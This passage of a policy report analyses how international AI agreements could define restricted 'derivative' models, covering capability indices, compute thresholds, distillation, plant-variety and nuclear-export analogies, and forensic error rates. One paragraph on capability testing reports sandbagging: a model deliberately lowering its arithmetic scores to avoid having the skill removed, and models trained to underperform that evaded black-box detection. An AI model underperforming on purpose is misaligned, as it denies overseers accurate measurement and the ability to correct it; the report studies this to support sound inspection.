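The argument for this definition is that a model's danger depends on what it can do. A criminal looking for flaws in a bank's software gets the same help from a copy of Mythos 5, a model trained on its answers, or an equally capable model whose developer never queried Mythos 5. Any test based on descent would leave the last of these unrestricted. Capability equivalence also exempts harmless descendants, such as a copy pruned so heavily that it has lost the dangerous skill, and inspectors don't have to work out how models are related.

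A capability-equivalence rule would burden developers who took nothing from the controlled model. A company that matched Mythos through its own research would lose the right to sell its model because a competitor got there first and a government restricted the competitor's product. As the rest of the industry catches up, the rule would limit what anyone may build. A country whose laboratories are behind would have little reason to sign such an agreement unless the leading country's laboratories also had to stop.

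The importance of covering independently developed models with equal capability depends on why the government restricted the first model. If it wanted to protect the owner's investment, such models are fair competition. If the capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, exempting them defeats much of the restriction's purpose. When four House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models could do what Fable did, they were in effect asking which purpose the restriction served.

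### A score on a general index

The simplest wording sets a line on a single scale. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Few models have taken all of them, so the index uses a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes fitting the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

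*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The index's units are arbitrary. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium effort setting, 150. Data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* show that GPT-5 mini, which scores about 142, solved 78% of a set of competition mathematics problems but only 19% of FrontierMath, a much harder set.

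The table shows recent scores. The first column comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the second from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and the third from Epoch's newsletter of 11 November and its report of 17 November.

| Model | Earlier score | 23 October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | | | 174 |
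| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | | | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 169 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | | 169 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | | 168 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | 166 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | | 166 | |

GPT-6 Astra gained three points between the first two columns, and Fable 5.1 gained two, probably because Epoch refits the index as new results arrive. If an agreement had set its threshold at 168, GPT-6 Astra would have been lawful at first and restricted later, although OpenAI had released no new version. A drafter could allow a margin of three points. But in October, five models from three companies were within three points of the top score, so with that margin, a rule against models "as capable as GPT-6 Astra" would have covered all five.

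A fixed line also doesn't last. If the best score is *S* and rises by *r* points a year, it will reach a line at *L* in (*L* − *S*)/*r* years. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a line drawn at 174 on 23 October, five points above the leading models, should have lasted a little over four months. Fable 5.2 reached it on 9 November, after 17 days.

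If a line were set at 188 on the day of Fable 5.2's release, leading models would reach it in a year at 14 points a year. Progress has been faster recently, with a gain of 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5.2. At that rate, about 19 points a year, they would reach the line in about nine months. The parties could keep raising the line, but no line above 174 would restrict Fable 5.2. If they left it at 188, it would soon cover every new leading model.

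Freezing the list of benchmarks would stop scores from drifting, but Epoch finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a difficulty of 150 and *a* = 0.1, the formula gives a model at 174 an expected score of 92% and a model at 180 an expected score of 95%. That gap is only about one and a half times its sampling error. If the difficulty were 175, the same two models would score about 48% and 62%, a gap of three times its sampling error. The parties would therefore have to keep adding harder tests, and each addition could move models across the threshold.

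One number may also not be enough to describe a model's abilities. Lee breaks the index down by subject and finds GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics, with a record 170, but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four abilities, partly because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI models. If ability has several dimensions, "equal to the controlled model" has no single meaning. Requiring a match on every dimension would exempt a rival that was slightly worse on one, while requiring a match on any one dimension would restrict models that were much weaker on most others.

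The choice of tests affects the ranking too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect leading models to have the most effect. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. A high index score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

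### Performance on named dangerous tasks

An agreement could instead set a ceiling only on the skill that worries its parties, so developers could go on improving translators and tutors. Epoch already publishes a cybersecurity version of its index. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, scored 165 on it. By October, Mantell and Stewart report, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached 160. They estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed-weight ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. A ceiling at Mythos Preview's score would have covered an American rival's model within six months, and would probably cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon afterwards.

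The ceiling may be broader than it looks, because a model that writes software well is usually good at finding flaws in it. Capability is also harder to measure in a single field. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests.

Whoever writes the tasks also has to decide whether to publish them. Companies that face penalties can reasonably ask to see the test their models must not pass. But once the tasks are public, solutions will appear on the web and in training data, and developers can train their models to do badly on those tasks. One compromise is to publish the type of task, the scoring method and some retired examples, while an inspectorate keeps the current tasks secret.

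### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A list of traits avoids numbers altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took this approach in a September 2026 bill that would ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill has not become law. It is part of a wider campaign, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes efforts in both the American and British legislatures.

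*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Neither definition depends on who built the system or what they built it from.

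The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers.

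Reason argues that models in use already have these traits. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the acceleration. A court would have to decide whether doubling the rate of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research. "Automate" is even harder to interpret, because the bill doesn't specify how much of the work a system must do, so the term could cover anything from a tool that labels data to a system that runs a whole laboratory.

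This vagueness has a purpose, because a trait doesn't become obsolete as a benchmark does, and a developer can't evade it by scoring just below a threshold. But according to Reason, the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained the model, and because the bill bans possession, the offence could begin as soon as training ends. A workable version would need a test for each trait, time to report unexpected results, and a safe way to hand over or delete the model. The bill's proposed agency could provide these, since its tasks include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities.

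### Training compute as a stand-in

Drafters use training compute in place of capability mainly because a developer knows before training starts how much compute it plans to use. Commerce did this with 4E091's threshold of 10^26 operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for identifying models that may be risky, and finds that the proposals generally set them lower than existing laws do. Miotti and Wasil modelled an early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

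The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with three limits:

- a ban on any training run above 10^24 operations;
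- a ban on further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations;
- advance reporting, inspection and written approval for any run above 10^22 operations.

These limits are much lower than those in the laws discussed earlier. Company A's training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be 120 times the first limit, and Company B's retraining would be 350 times the second. Training DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24, would also have been unlawful. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 that already existed in mid-2025. Many have published weights, so the draft is meant to keep anyone from improving them much rather than to stop people from using them.

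Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will do before training it. They therefore treat computational resources as "an available proxy". Inspectors can also verify compute more easily than capability, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Their draft agreement would require every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to operate in a declared and monitored facility.

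The draft defines superintelligence by ability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would not have to show that a suspect model meets this definition. Instead, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. This works much like a presumption of descent, except that a count of operations triggers it and the developer's only real defence is prior authorisation. Capability matters again during training, when the coalition's technical body could ask for copies of a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 training operations and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

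Compute is an imperfect guide to capability because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues respond by setting the limits low, restricting research into better methods, and letting the body's director lower a threshold immediately for up to 30 days in an emergency. The United States and China would both have to approve a longer change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* records a disagreement over whether to count compute spent after the initial training, including when people use the model. The draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not use, although a model that spends longer reasoning about a question often gives a better answer.

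### How distillation weakens a compute limit

A student model gets much of its ability from its teacher, but the student's count of training operations does not include those used to train the teacher. The draft's definitions and its article on training do not mention distillation. They treat fine-tuning on a teacher's answers like any other training, so only the number of operations matters.

That number can be small. The table applies the rule of six operations per weight per token to a student with 32 billion weights, about the size of s1.1-32B. The student already existed when the agreement began and is trained on each token once. The amounts of text come from the earlier discussion of the extraction campaigns.

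| Text from the teacher | Tokens | Operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 | 6.4 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^21 | No report or approval |
| Low estimate for the three campaigns against Claude | 1.5 × 10^11 | 2.9 × 10^22 | Approval required |
| High estimate for the same campaigns | 4.0 × 10^11 | 7.7 × 10^22 | Approval required |
| Amount that reaches the limit on further training | 5.2 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^23 | Banned above this |

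If the teacher took 10^26 operations to train, the figure in the first row is about one eighty-thousandth of that. Even with its earlier training included, the student took only about a thirtieth of the teacher's total, since Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of s1.1-32B, on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Under a treaty that measured ability by compute, the student would rank far below its teacher even if the two were close in the subject it was trained on.

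They might not be close, and a model won't learn biology from a few billion tokens of mathematics. The weakness is greatest when the concern is a single skill that a model can learn from a modest amount of text.

The draft gives inspectors some control over training runs above 10^22 operations. Developers must hand over all their training data and use only approved techniques, so the technical body could leave distillation off the approved list. Nobody checks runs below that threshold. Lowering it would cover more student models but also many hobbyists, since a run of 10^22 operations already takes only about a week on 16 H100s.

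The parties could instead add the teacher's compute to the student's. Every student of a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would then exceed the limit, even a hobby model trained on a hundred of its answers, unless the drafters also set a minimum amount of training on the teacher's outputs. Setting that minimum would require the output test again, with its purpose conditions, shares of training data and imperfect forensics. Compute can serve as a proxy for capability, without considering a model's ancestry, only while developers train their models independently of one another.

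### What a capability test can establish

Testing ability has a practical advantage over testing descent, because an examiner can often do it by querying the suspect model. Once the parties have recorded the controlled model's score, that model's owner needn't provide weights, data or logs. If the suspect model is sold to the public, the examiner may not need its developer's cooperation either. If a company keeps the model for its own use, an agreement would need to give the examiner a right of access.

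When a model solves a new and well-guarded problem, the examiner learns that it can solve such problems. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts, and an attacker who can check the results automatically may make thousands. If an examiner sees no success in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. After a hundred failures, that upper limit is about 3%.

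A score also depends on the test set-up. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini's results by effort setting because the same weights perform differently with more reasoning. Instructions and tools also affect scores. Epoch AI's 16 runs of one benchmark averaged 0.55, give or take 0.03, and it attributed the difference from other published results to evaluation settings, which testers often don't report in full. An agreement would have to fix the tools, time and number of attempts, and should set them generously, since a determined user won't stop at the default settings.

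A restriction on a model's weights should depend on what the model can do without its safeguards, since anyone who obtained the weights might be able to remove those safeguards. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.2 is a Mythos model with added protections, in this case for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A tester who asks Fable 5.2 to attack a computer system learns mostly about those protections. That may be the right thing to measure for a model on its developer's servers, because customers get the model with its protections in place.

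Some models may perform below their ability on purpose. In a 2024 test by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arithmetic accuracy fell from 99% to 34% after it found a document indicating that high scores would lead its developers to remove the skill. A developer facing a ban would also have a motive to train a model to look weak. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, training some to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify which. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Briefly training the models on a correct demonstration recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform. Inspectors who suspect concealment may therefore need permission to fine-tune the model,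 which requires much more than black-box access.

Leaked test material has the opposite effect. If a model has seen the answers in training, its score overstates its ability, and the rule may restrict a model that can't do the dangerous task. Mantell and Stewart describe one way to check for this. Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that players have discussed online for nearly a decade, and then on a sequel released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures don't show how much prior knowledge helped, but they suggest that the model wasn't relying on it alone. Benchmarks can have other faults. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, approved one, judged three flawed and lacked enough information to grade the other four.

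Sampling error matters most for models near the threshold. If the rule restricts any model that completes at least 80 of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 78% will be restricted more than a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 82% will go unrestricted about a quarter of the time. More tasks would reduce both errors, but good tests of dangerous skills are expensive to write, and the examiner can't reuse them forever.

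### Narrow models, near misses and combinations

A general index can miss a specialised model. The virus model in the earlier example might be unable to read a question in English, so it would score close to zero on most of Epoch's 41 benchmarks. It might also need far less compute than any treaty threshold. Only a test in its own field would find it, so the parties must have thought of that field in advance.

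A little further training, like the 1,000 worked solutions behind s1.1-32B, may push a model from just under the capability threshold to above it. Sanders and Casar include systems that someone can "easily" modify to qualify, but their summary gives no measure of ease. A drafter could supply one by requiring that each model be tested after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, such as 10^22 operations, with the best data available to the examiner. This would suit open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. For a closed-weight model, the amount should reflect the fine-tuning that the developer offers its customers, unless the parties worry about theft of the weights.

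Several lawful models may also do together what none of them can do alone. By Lee's figures, a program that sent mathematics questions to GPT-6 Astra and programming tasks to Fable 5.1 would score about 170 in mathematics and 167 in programming, a combination neither model reached alone. More complex systems have one model plan the work, a second carry it out and a third check the result.

Both suppliers would comply with a rule that tests models one at a time. A compute limit wouldn't cover the combination either, because connecting the two models involved no new training. The American bill covers AI "systems" and bans possessing them, so it could apply to whoever connected the models. That could be an ordinary customer with two subscriptions and a short script, who would have no practical way of knowing that the result exceeded the capability limit.

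## Combining the tests into one rule

Each definition of a derivative excludes some models that matter and includes some that don't. Because these errors differ between definitions, an agreement can combine them, using one to restrict models and another only to decide whose records to inspect.

| Definition | What an enforcer must prove | Access needed | What it misses | Who it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
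| Weight reuse | The model contains weights trained in the controlled model | Both models' weights; replies alone give weaker evidence | Students trained on the controlled model's answers | Models that share only a published base with the controlled model |
| Training on outputs | The developer trained the model on the controlled model's answers | Query logs and training records, with text tests as support | Copies made without new answers | Developers who picked up the answers from web pages |
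| Architecture | The designs match and the developer had the secret design | Both designs, and evidence of how the developer got one | Students and copies with a changed design | Anyone who follows a published design, if a match is enough |
| Training data | The developer trained on a particular dataset | Token probabilities, with held-out passages or planted markers | Models that learned the same skill from other data | Nearly everyone, if public text counts |
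| Capability | The model performs as well on agreed tasks | Permission to query the model, sometimes without its safeguards | Narrow models, hidden abilities and combinations of models | Developers who took nothing from the controlled model |
| Extraction | Someone took the answers by fraud or against the owner's terms | The provider's access logs | The distilled model itself, and any training that the owner allowed | Customers who commit minor breaches of the terms |

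### Stricter duties for copies than for students

An agreement could apply the controlled model's restrictions to copies of its weights, including quantised, fine-tuned and merged ones. A student's developer would have to declare the teacher and submit the student for a capability test. The full restrictions would apply to the student only if it did about as well as the controlled model at the dangerous task. A matching design or shared public data would create no duty, although an inspector could cite either when asking for records.

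The main reason to treat students more lightly than copies is that the evidence of their origin is weaker. An examiner with both models' weights can run a test in which an accidental match is extremely unlikely, but Chen and Du's test for a named teacher can't return a p-value below about 0.02 without many more comparison models. A copy also starts with everything the controlled model can do, while a student may have learned very little.

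The case against lighter duties is that a good student can be as dangerous as a copy. Maldonado warns that distilled models may inherit a leading model's capabilities without its safeguards. The capability test partly addresses this by moving a strong student into the stricter tier. But testing takes time, and a developer who publishes the weights in the meantime can't take them back. The agreement could bar developers from releasing a student's weights until testing is done, but let them offer it through their own servers.

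Some models combine both routes. A fine-tuned copy of a student should stay in the student tier, because otherwise the developer could end its duties with a few hours of extra training. A merge that includes the controlled model's weights should count as a copy unless its developer shows that those weights make up a negligible share of the merge.

### How plant-variety law shifts the burden of proof

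Plant breeders have long argued about a similar problem, in which one company breeds a successful variety and another changes a trait or two and sells the result as its own. The 1991 convention of UPOV, the international union that protects new plant varieties, extends the first breeder's rights to varieties "essentially derived" from the original. UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023) reproduces the three conditions in Article 14(5). The new variety must be predominantly derived from the initial variety and retain its essential characteristics. It must also be clearly distinguishable from the initial variety, and it must conform to that variety in its essential characteristics, except for differences caused by the derivation.

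The convention gives no percentage. According to UPOV's notes, which don't bind its members, a predominantly derived variety keeps almost the whole genome of the initial one, and similarity thresholds for each crop might help where a variety has several parents. Evidence from the first breeder may then justify requiring the second to prove, for instance from the breeding history, that its variety is not essentially derived.

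For maize, the International Seed Federation (ISF, 2014), an industry body, compares two lines at 3,072 places in the genome. At 91% similarity, the burden of proof shifts to the breeder of the suspected variety, and 95% similarity strongly indicates predominant derivation. Arbitrators should then also consider other evidence, including breeding records and how the plants look and perform.

Suppose two maize lines match at 60% of the places. A line bred from an ordinary cross gets about half its genome from each parent, and 60% of the other half matches anyway, so it should match either parent at about 80% of the places. Crossing the offspring back to the first parent raises the expected match with that parent to 90%, and a second backcross raises it to 95%. The thresholds therefore identify lines bred by repeated backcrossing. But if the two original lines had matched at 85%, a line from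 an ordinary cross would match each parent at 92.5% on average, which would shift the burden of proof even though the breeder had used both parents equally.

For this reason the federation, in slides presented at UPOV, tied each threshold to the genetic variability within the species. UPOV also warns in its notes that high similarity alone does not establish derivation. Two offspring of the same cross may be very similar, and so may varieties that breeders developed separately from a common pool of material while aiming for the same kind of plant. The equivalents among AI models are models fine-tuned from the same base and independent models trained on much the same public text.

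Setting the threshold too low does harm even if courts reach the right result. Euroseeds (2024), the European seed industry's association, expects this to lead to more unjustified cases. Breeders could still prove their innocence, but they would spend time and money doing so, and might stop working with competitors' varieties. The agronomist John Stephen C. Smith supports clarity on condition that it doesn't create perverse incentives, but a clear threshold would create one. If a treaty published a percentage below which no one would investigate, some developers would aim for just below it.

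The maize figures also depend on the measuring method. The threshold was 82% with an older set of markers, and ISF recalibrated it to 91% when the markers changed. ISF reviews the thresholds every five years and advises keeping a set of plant lines in long-term storage so that later methods can be calibrated against them. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep a set of models whose histories it knows and use them to recheck its thresholds whenever examiners adopt a new test.

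### Why a genetic threshold does not carry over

An AI agreement would do better to borrow the two-stage structure but express its thresholds as p-values from a named test rather than as percentages. Meeting the first threshold would require the developer to produce records, and meeting a much stricter one would count as strong evidence of descent. Percentages suit maize because all maize lines have essentially the same genome layout, so an examiner can compare the same places in any two of them, but models with different architectures have no corresponding places. Even when the architectures match, a percentage can mislead, as it did when Upstage's accuser relied on a 96.8% similarity between scaling factors. A student trained from its own random weights has none of its teacher's weights to compare.

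The consequences also differ. ASTA, the American seed trade association, reports that breeders who end up with a derived variety usually ask the original's owner for a commercial licence. But a developer subject to a security restriction may have no licence to buy. In the plant system, the industry has also agreed on thresholds for only six crops.

Another risk is that the outcome may depend on how a court interprets the definition, as it did in a British case from March 2026. The University of California, Riverside had made a mandarin, Tang Gold, by irradiating a protected variety, Nadorcott. Under UPOV's notes, a mutant with a single parent is automatically "predominantly derived". But Bosse (2026) reports in *'Tang Gold' is not essentially derived from 'Nadorcott' plant variety* that Mr Justice Mellor ruled that Tang Gold was not essentially derived. Nadorcott produces seeds when insects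 pollinate it and Tang Gold doesn't. The judge held that this was an essential characteristic because growers of Tang Gold don't need nets to keep bees away. He thought the EU regulation, which is worded differently, might lead to a different result. Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek (2020) had likewise concluded in *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived* that the status of plants made with new breeding techniques depends on each law's definition and how courts interpret it.

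If an AI agreement counted a model as a derivative only when it retained the controlled model's "essential characteristics", a developer could admit copying the weights and still argue that fine-tuning had changed something essential. The copy tier should therefore have no such condition. A developer whose copy has lost the dangerous skill could instead apply to have it released from the restrictions, and would have to show that the skill was gone.

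A presumption of descent also needs deadlines, with temporary measures while the parties argue, because leading AI models are overtaken within months. Court cases can take far longer. Nadorcott's owners had also sued in Spain and South Africa, and Mellor noted that those cases had gone 17 and 11 years without a first judgment.

### How nuclear suppliers presumed copying

Governments that export nuclear technology once adopted a presumption that nobody could rebut. Their original guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), covered plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or produce heavy water. Any of these plants can help a country make material for a bomb, and a country that buys one may learn enough to build another.

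Before the transfer, the recipient had to agree to safeguards (inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency) on any plant "of the same type" that it later built. An annex defined the type by the physical process, so all gas-centrifuge plants were of the same type. This commitment covered plants that began operating within an agreed period of at least 20 years, starting when the supplied plant, or one built after the transfer of technology, first operated. During that period, there was a "conclusive presumption" that any plant of the same type used the transferred technology.

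Suppose a supplied centrifuge plant opened in 1980 and the recipient opened a second one in 1995. Inspectors could enter the second plant without showing that anyone had copied the first, even if there was proof that local engineers had designed it independently.

Such a harsh presumption was tolerable because the recipient had agreed to it in exchange for the technology, and because it led to inspection of the second plant, which could keep operating. An AI agreement could offer a similar bargain to companies that receive a controlled model's weights under licence. Each company would agree that, for two years, inspectors could examine any large model it trained with a similar design, without first having to show that the model descended from the controlled one.

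The comparison fails for most other developers. Few countries had enrichment plants of any kind, but language models share so much of their design that "same type" would cover most of the industry, or almost nobody if drafters defined it by exact settings. People who download published weights are mostly anonymous and have promised the supplying government nothing. Twenty years is also far too long in a field where developers replace their leading models several times a year.

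The suppliers later changed their approach. The first revision, which the IAEA also published, kept the "same type" undertaking, but the main text of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) omits it. Suppliers now ask recipients without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, so it matters less whether one plant copies another. For established enrichment technologies, they also avoid transferring the enabling design as far as practicable and seek terms that "do not permit or enable replication". The nearest AI equivalent is to let a foreign customer query a model on its owner's servers without receiving the weights. The customer could not copy the weights but could still train a student model on the answers.

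### Declared ancestry, with tests as a check

Both presumptions compensate for missing records. An agreement could instead require developers to keep those records and declare each model's ancestry when they release it or begin using it commercially. A declaration would name the source of the starting weights, every model merged into them, any model whose answers made up a substantial part of the data in a training stage, and any listed dataset. The developer would also keep its starting weights, some early checkpoints, the order of its training data and its compute logs. Owners of controlled models would keep the query logs and training order that examiners need for comparison.

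A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model could comply by naming the original model, as Hugging Face's labels already allow. Developers would need fuller records only above a compute threshold. Digital signatures could show that nobody altered a record after it was filed, but not that the record was accurate.

Declarations make some violations easier to prove. A weight match alone often doesn't show which model descends from the other. But if a developer has declared that it started from random weights, a match with any model finished before its training began contradicts the declaration, whether that model is a parent or a more distant relative. Once the examiner had ruled out a shared random seed, the inspectorate could penalise the false declaration while it worked out how the models were related. Honest developers benefit too, as Upstage did when its training records cleared its name.

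### What error rates allow

Inspectors would still have to look for false or missing declarations. Suppose they compare 100,000 models with each of 20 controlled parents, which makes 2 million pairs. Suppose also that 200 of these pairs are a parent and its descendant, and that the test detects 95% of those. The table shows how many of the test's flags would be right. The last column assumes that developers have honestly declared 180 of the 200 descendants, leaving 20 for inspectors to find.

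| False positive rate | Unrelated pairs flagged | Descendants found, of 200 | Share of flags that are right | Share if developers have declared 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 2,000 | 190 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 200 | 190 | 49% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 20 | 190 | 90% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 | 190 | 99% | 90% |

At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, the test is useful for screening because it reduces 2 million pairs to about 2,190. Inspectors can check most of the flagged pairs that involve open-weight models by comparing weights, without bothering the developers. The test would be a bad basis for sanctions, since about ten of every eleven accusations would be false. The last column also shows that honest declarations make the remaining flags less reliable, because fewer descendants are left to find while the number of false matches stays the same.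 Inspectors therefore need a stricter test as compliance improves.

A match on the same test is much more conclusive when the company is already under suspicion. A match is 950 times as likely for a descendant (probability 0.95) as for an unrelated model (0.001). In the full screen, the odds that a given pair is related start at about 1 to 10,000, and a match raises them only to about 1 to 10. If access logs and a missing declaration had already made descent as likely as not, a match would raise the odds to 950 to 1. An agreement could therefore accept a weaker forensic result when independent evidence points to the same developer, but the examiner shouldn't use the match to justify the initial suspicion.

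A false-match rate of 1 in a million is hard to achieve. A stricter threshold usually makes a test miss more descendants, so the table's 95% is optimistic for the bottom row. Showing the rate by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 3 million comparisons between unrelated models with no false matches. The Stemma benchmark had 672. Exact tests on weights don't need these comparisons because the error rate can be calculated from the training method, but that calculation can't allow for a mislabelled file or a shared seed. Before imposing sanctions, an inspectorate should have a second laboratory repeat the comparison with files whose origin it has checked, and let the developer respond.

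Using two tests in sequence also reduces false matches. If a black-box screen flags 2,000 unrelated pairs and a white-box test wrongly confirms one in a thousand of them, about two remain. This assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. Neither test would distinguish a parent's derivatives from models that only share its base model. If one of the 20 parents was fine-tuned from a popular open-weight model with 5,000 other descendants, up to 5,000 siblings could match it, because the tests would correctly detect shared ancestry even though the siblings don't derive from that parent.

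Maldonado wants American standards bodies to develop methods of forensic attribution, which could include agreed error rates and reference models.

### Claude, Kimi and Cursor

The definitions can be applied to Composer 2, a coding model that Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, released in March 2026. Anysphere didn't mention at launch that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. It confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a congratulatory statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said that Anysphere used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

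A month earlier, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of extracting Claude's capabilities through fraudulent accounts. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, reported that China's foreign ministry called the wider American allegations groundless. No one can tell from Anthropic's access logs whether Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers. The White House later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, but that doesn't affect this chain because Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, after Cursor had released both Composer 2 and its successor.

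The table supposes first that an agreement restricts the Claude models that Moonshot allegedly queried, and then that it restricts Kimi K2.5 instead.

| Definition | Claude restricted: is Kimi K2.5 covered? | Claude restricted: is Composer 2 covered? | Kimi K2.5 restricted: is Composer 2 covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reuse | No, on the facts alleged | No | Yes |
| Training on outputs | Yes, if Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers | Only if the rule follows a student's descendants | Only if Cursor also trained on Kimi's answers |
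| Architecture | Unknown, because Claude's design is secret | Unknown | Yes, if Cursor kept the design |
| Training data | Yes, if any shared public text counts | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, through the training it inherited |
| Capability | Depends on the tasks | Yes, on Cursor's own benchmark | Probably, in coding |
| Extraction | Moonshot may be liable, but the model is not restricted | Cursor is not liable for Moonshot's acts | No, because Kimi is open-weight |

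The capability row uses a comparison by Composer's own developer. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports CursorBench scores of 61.3 for Composer 2, 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If Opus 4.6 had been the controlled model, a rule based on this benchmark would have restricted both Composer 2 and GPT-5.4, which belongs to a different company. Composer 2 might have scored well below Opus 4.6 on a broader set of tasks, since Cursor trained it for programming.

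Any traces of Claude in Composer's answers might have come through Kimi, from web pages, or directly from Claude, which Cursor also uses in its product. Only the training records for Kimi and Composer could show which.

Under a tiered rule, the result would depend on which model the agreement restricted. If it restricted Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 would count as a copy and face the same restrictions as K2.5. If it restricted Claude, and inspectors established that Moonshot had trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, K2.5 would count as a student and Composer 2 as a modified copy of a student, and both would need capability tests. Without proof of the training, neither would be restricted, even if Moonshot were penalized for extracting Claude's answers.

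### Where a chain should end

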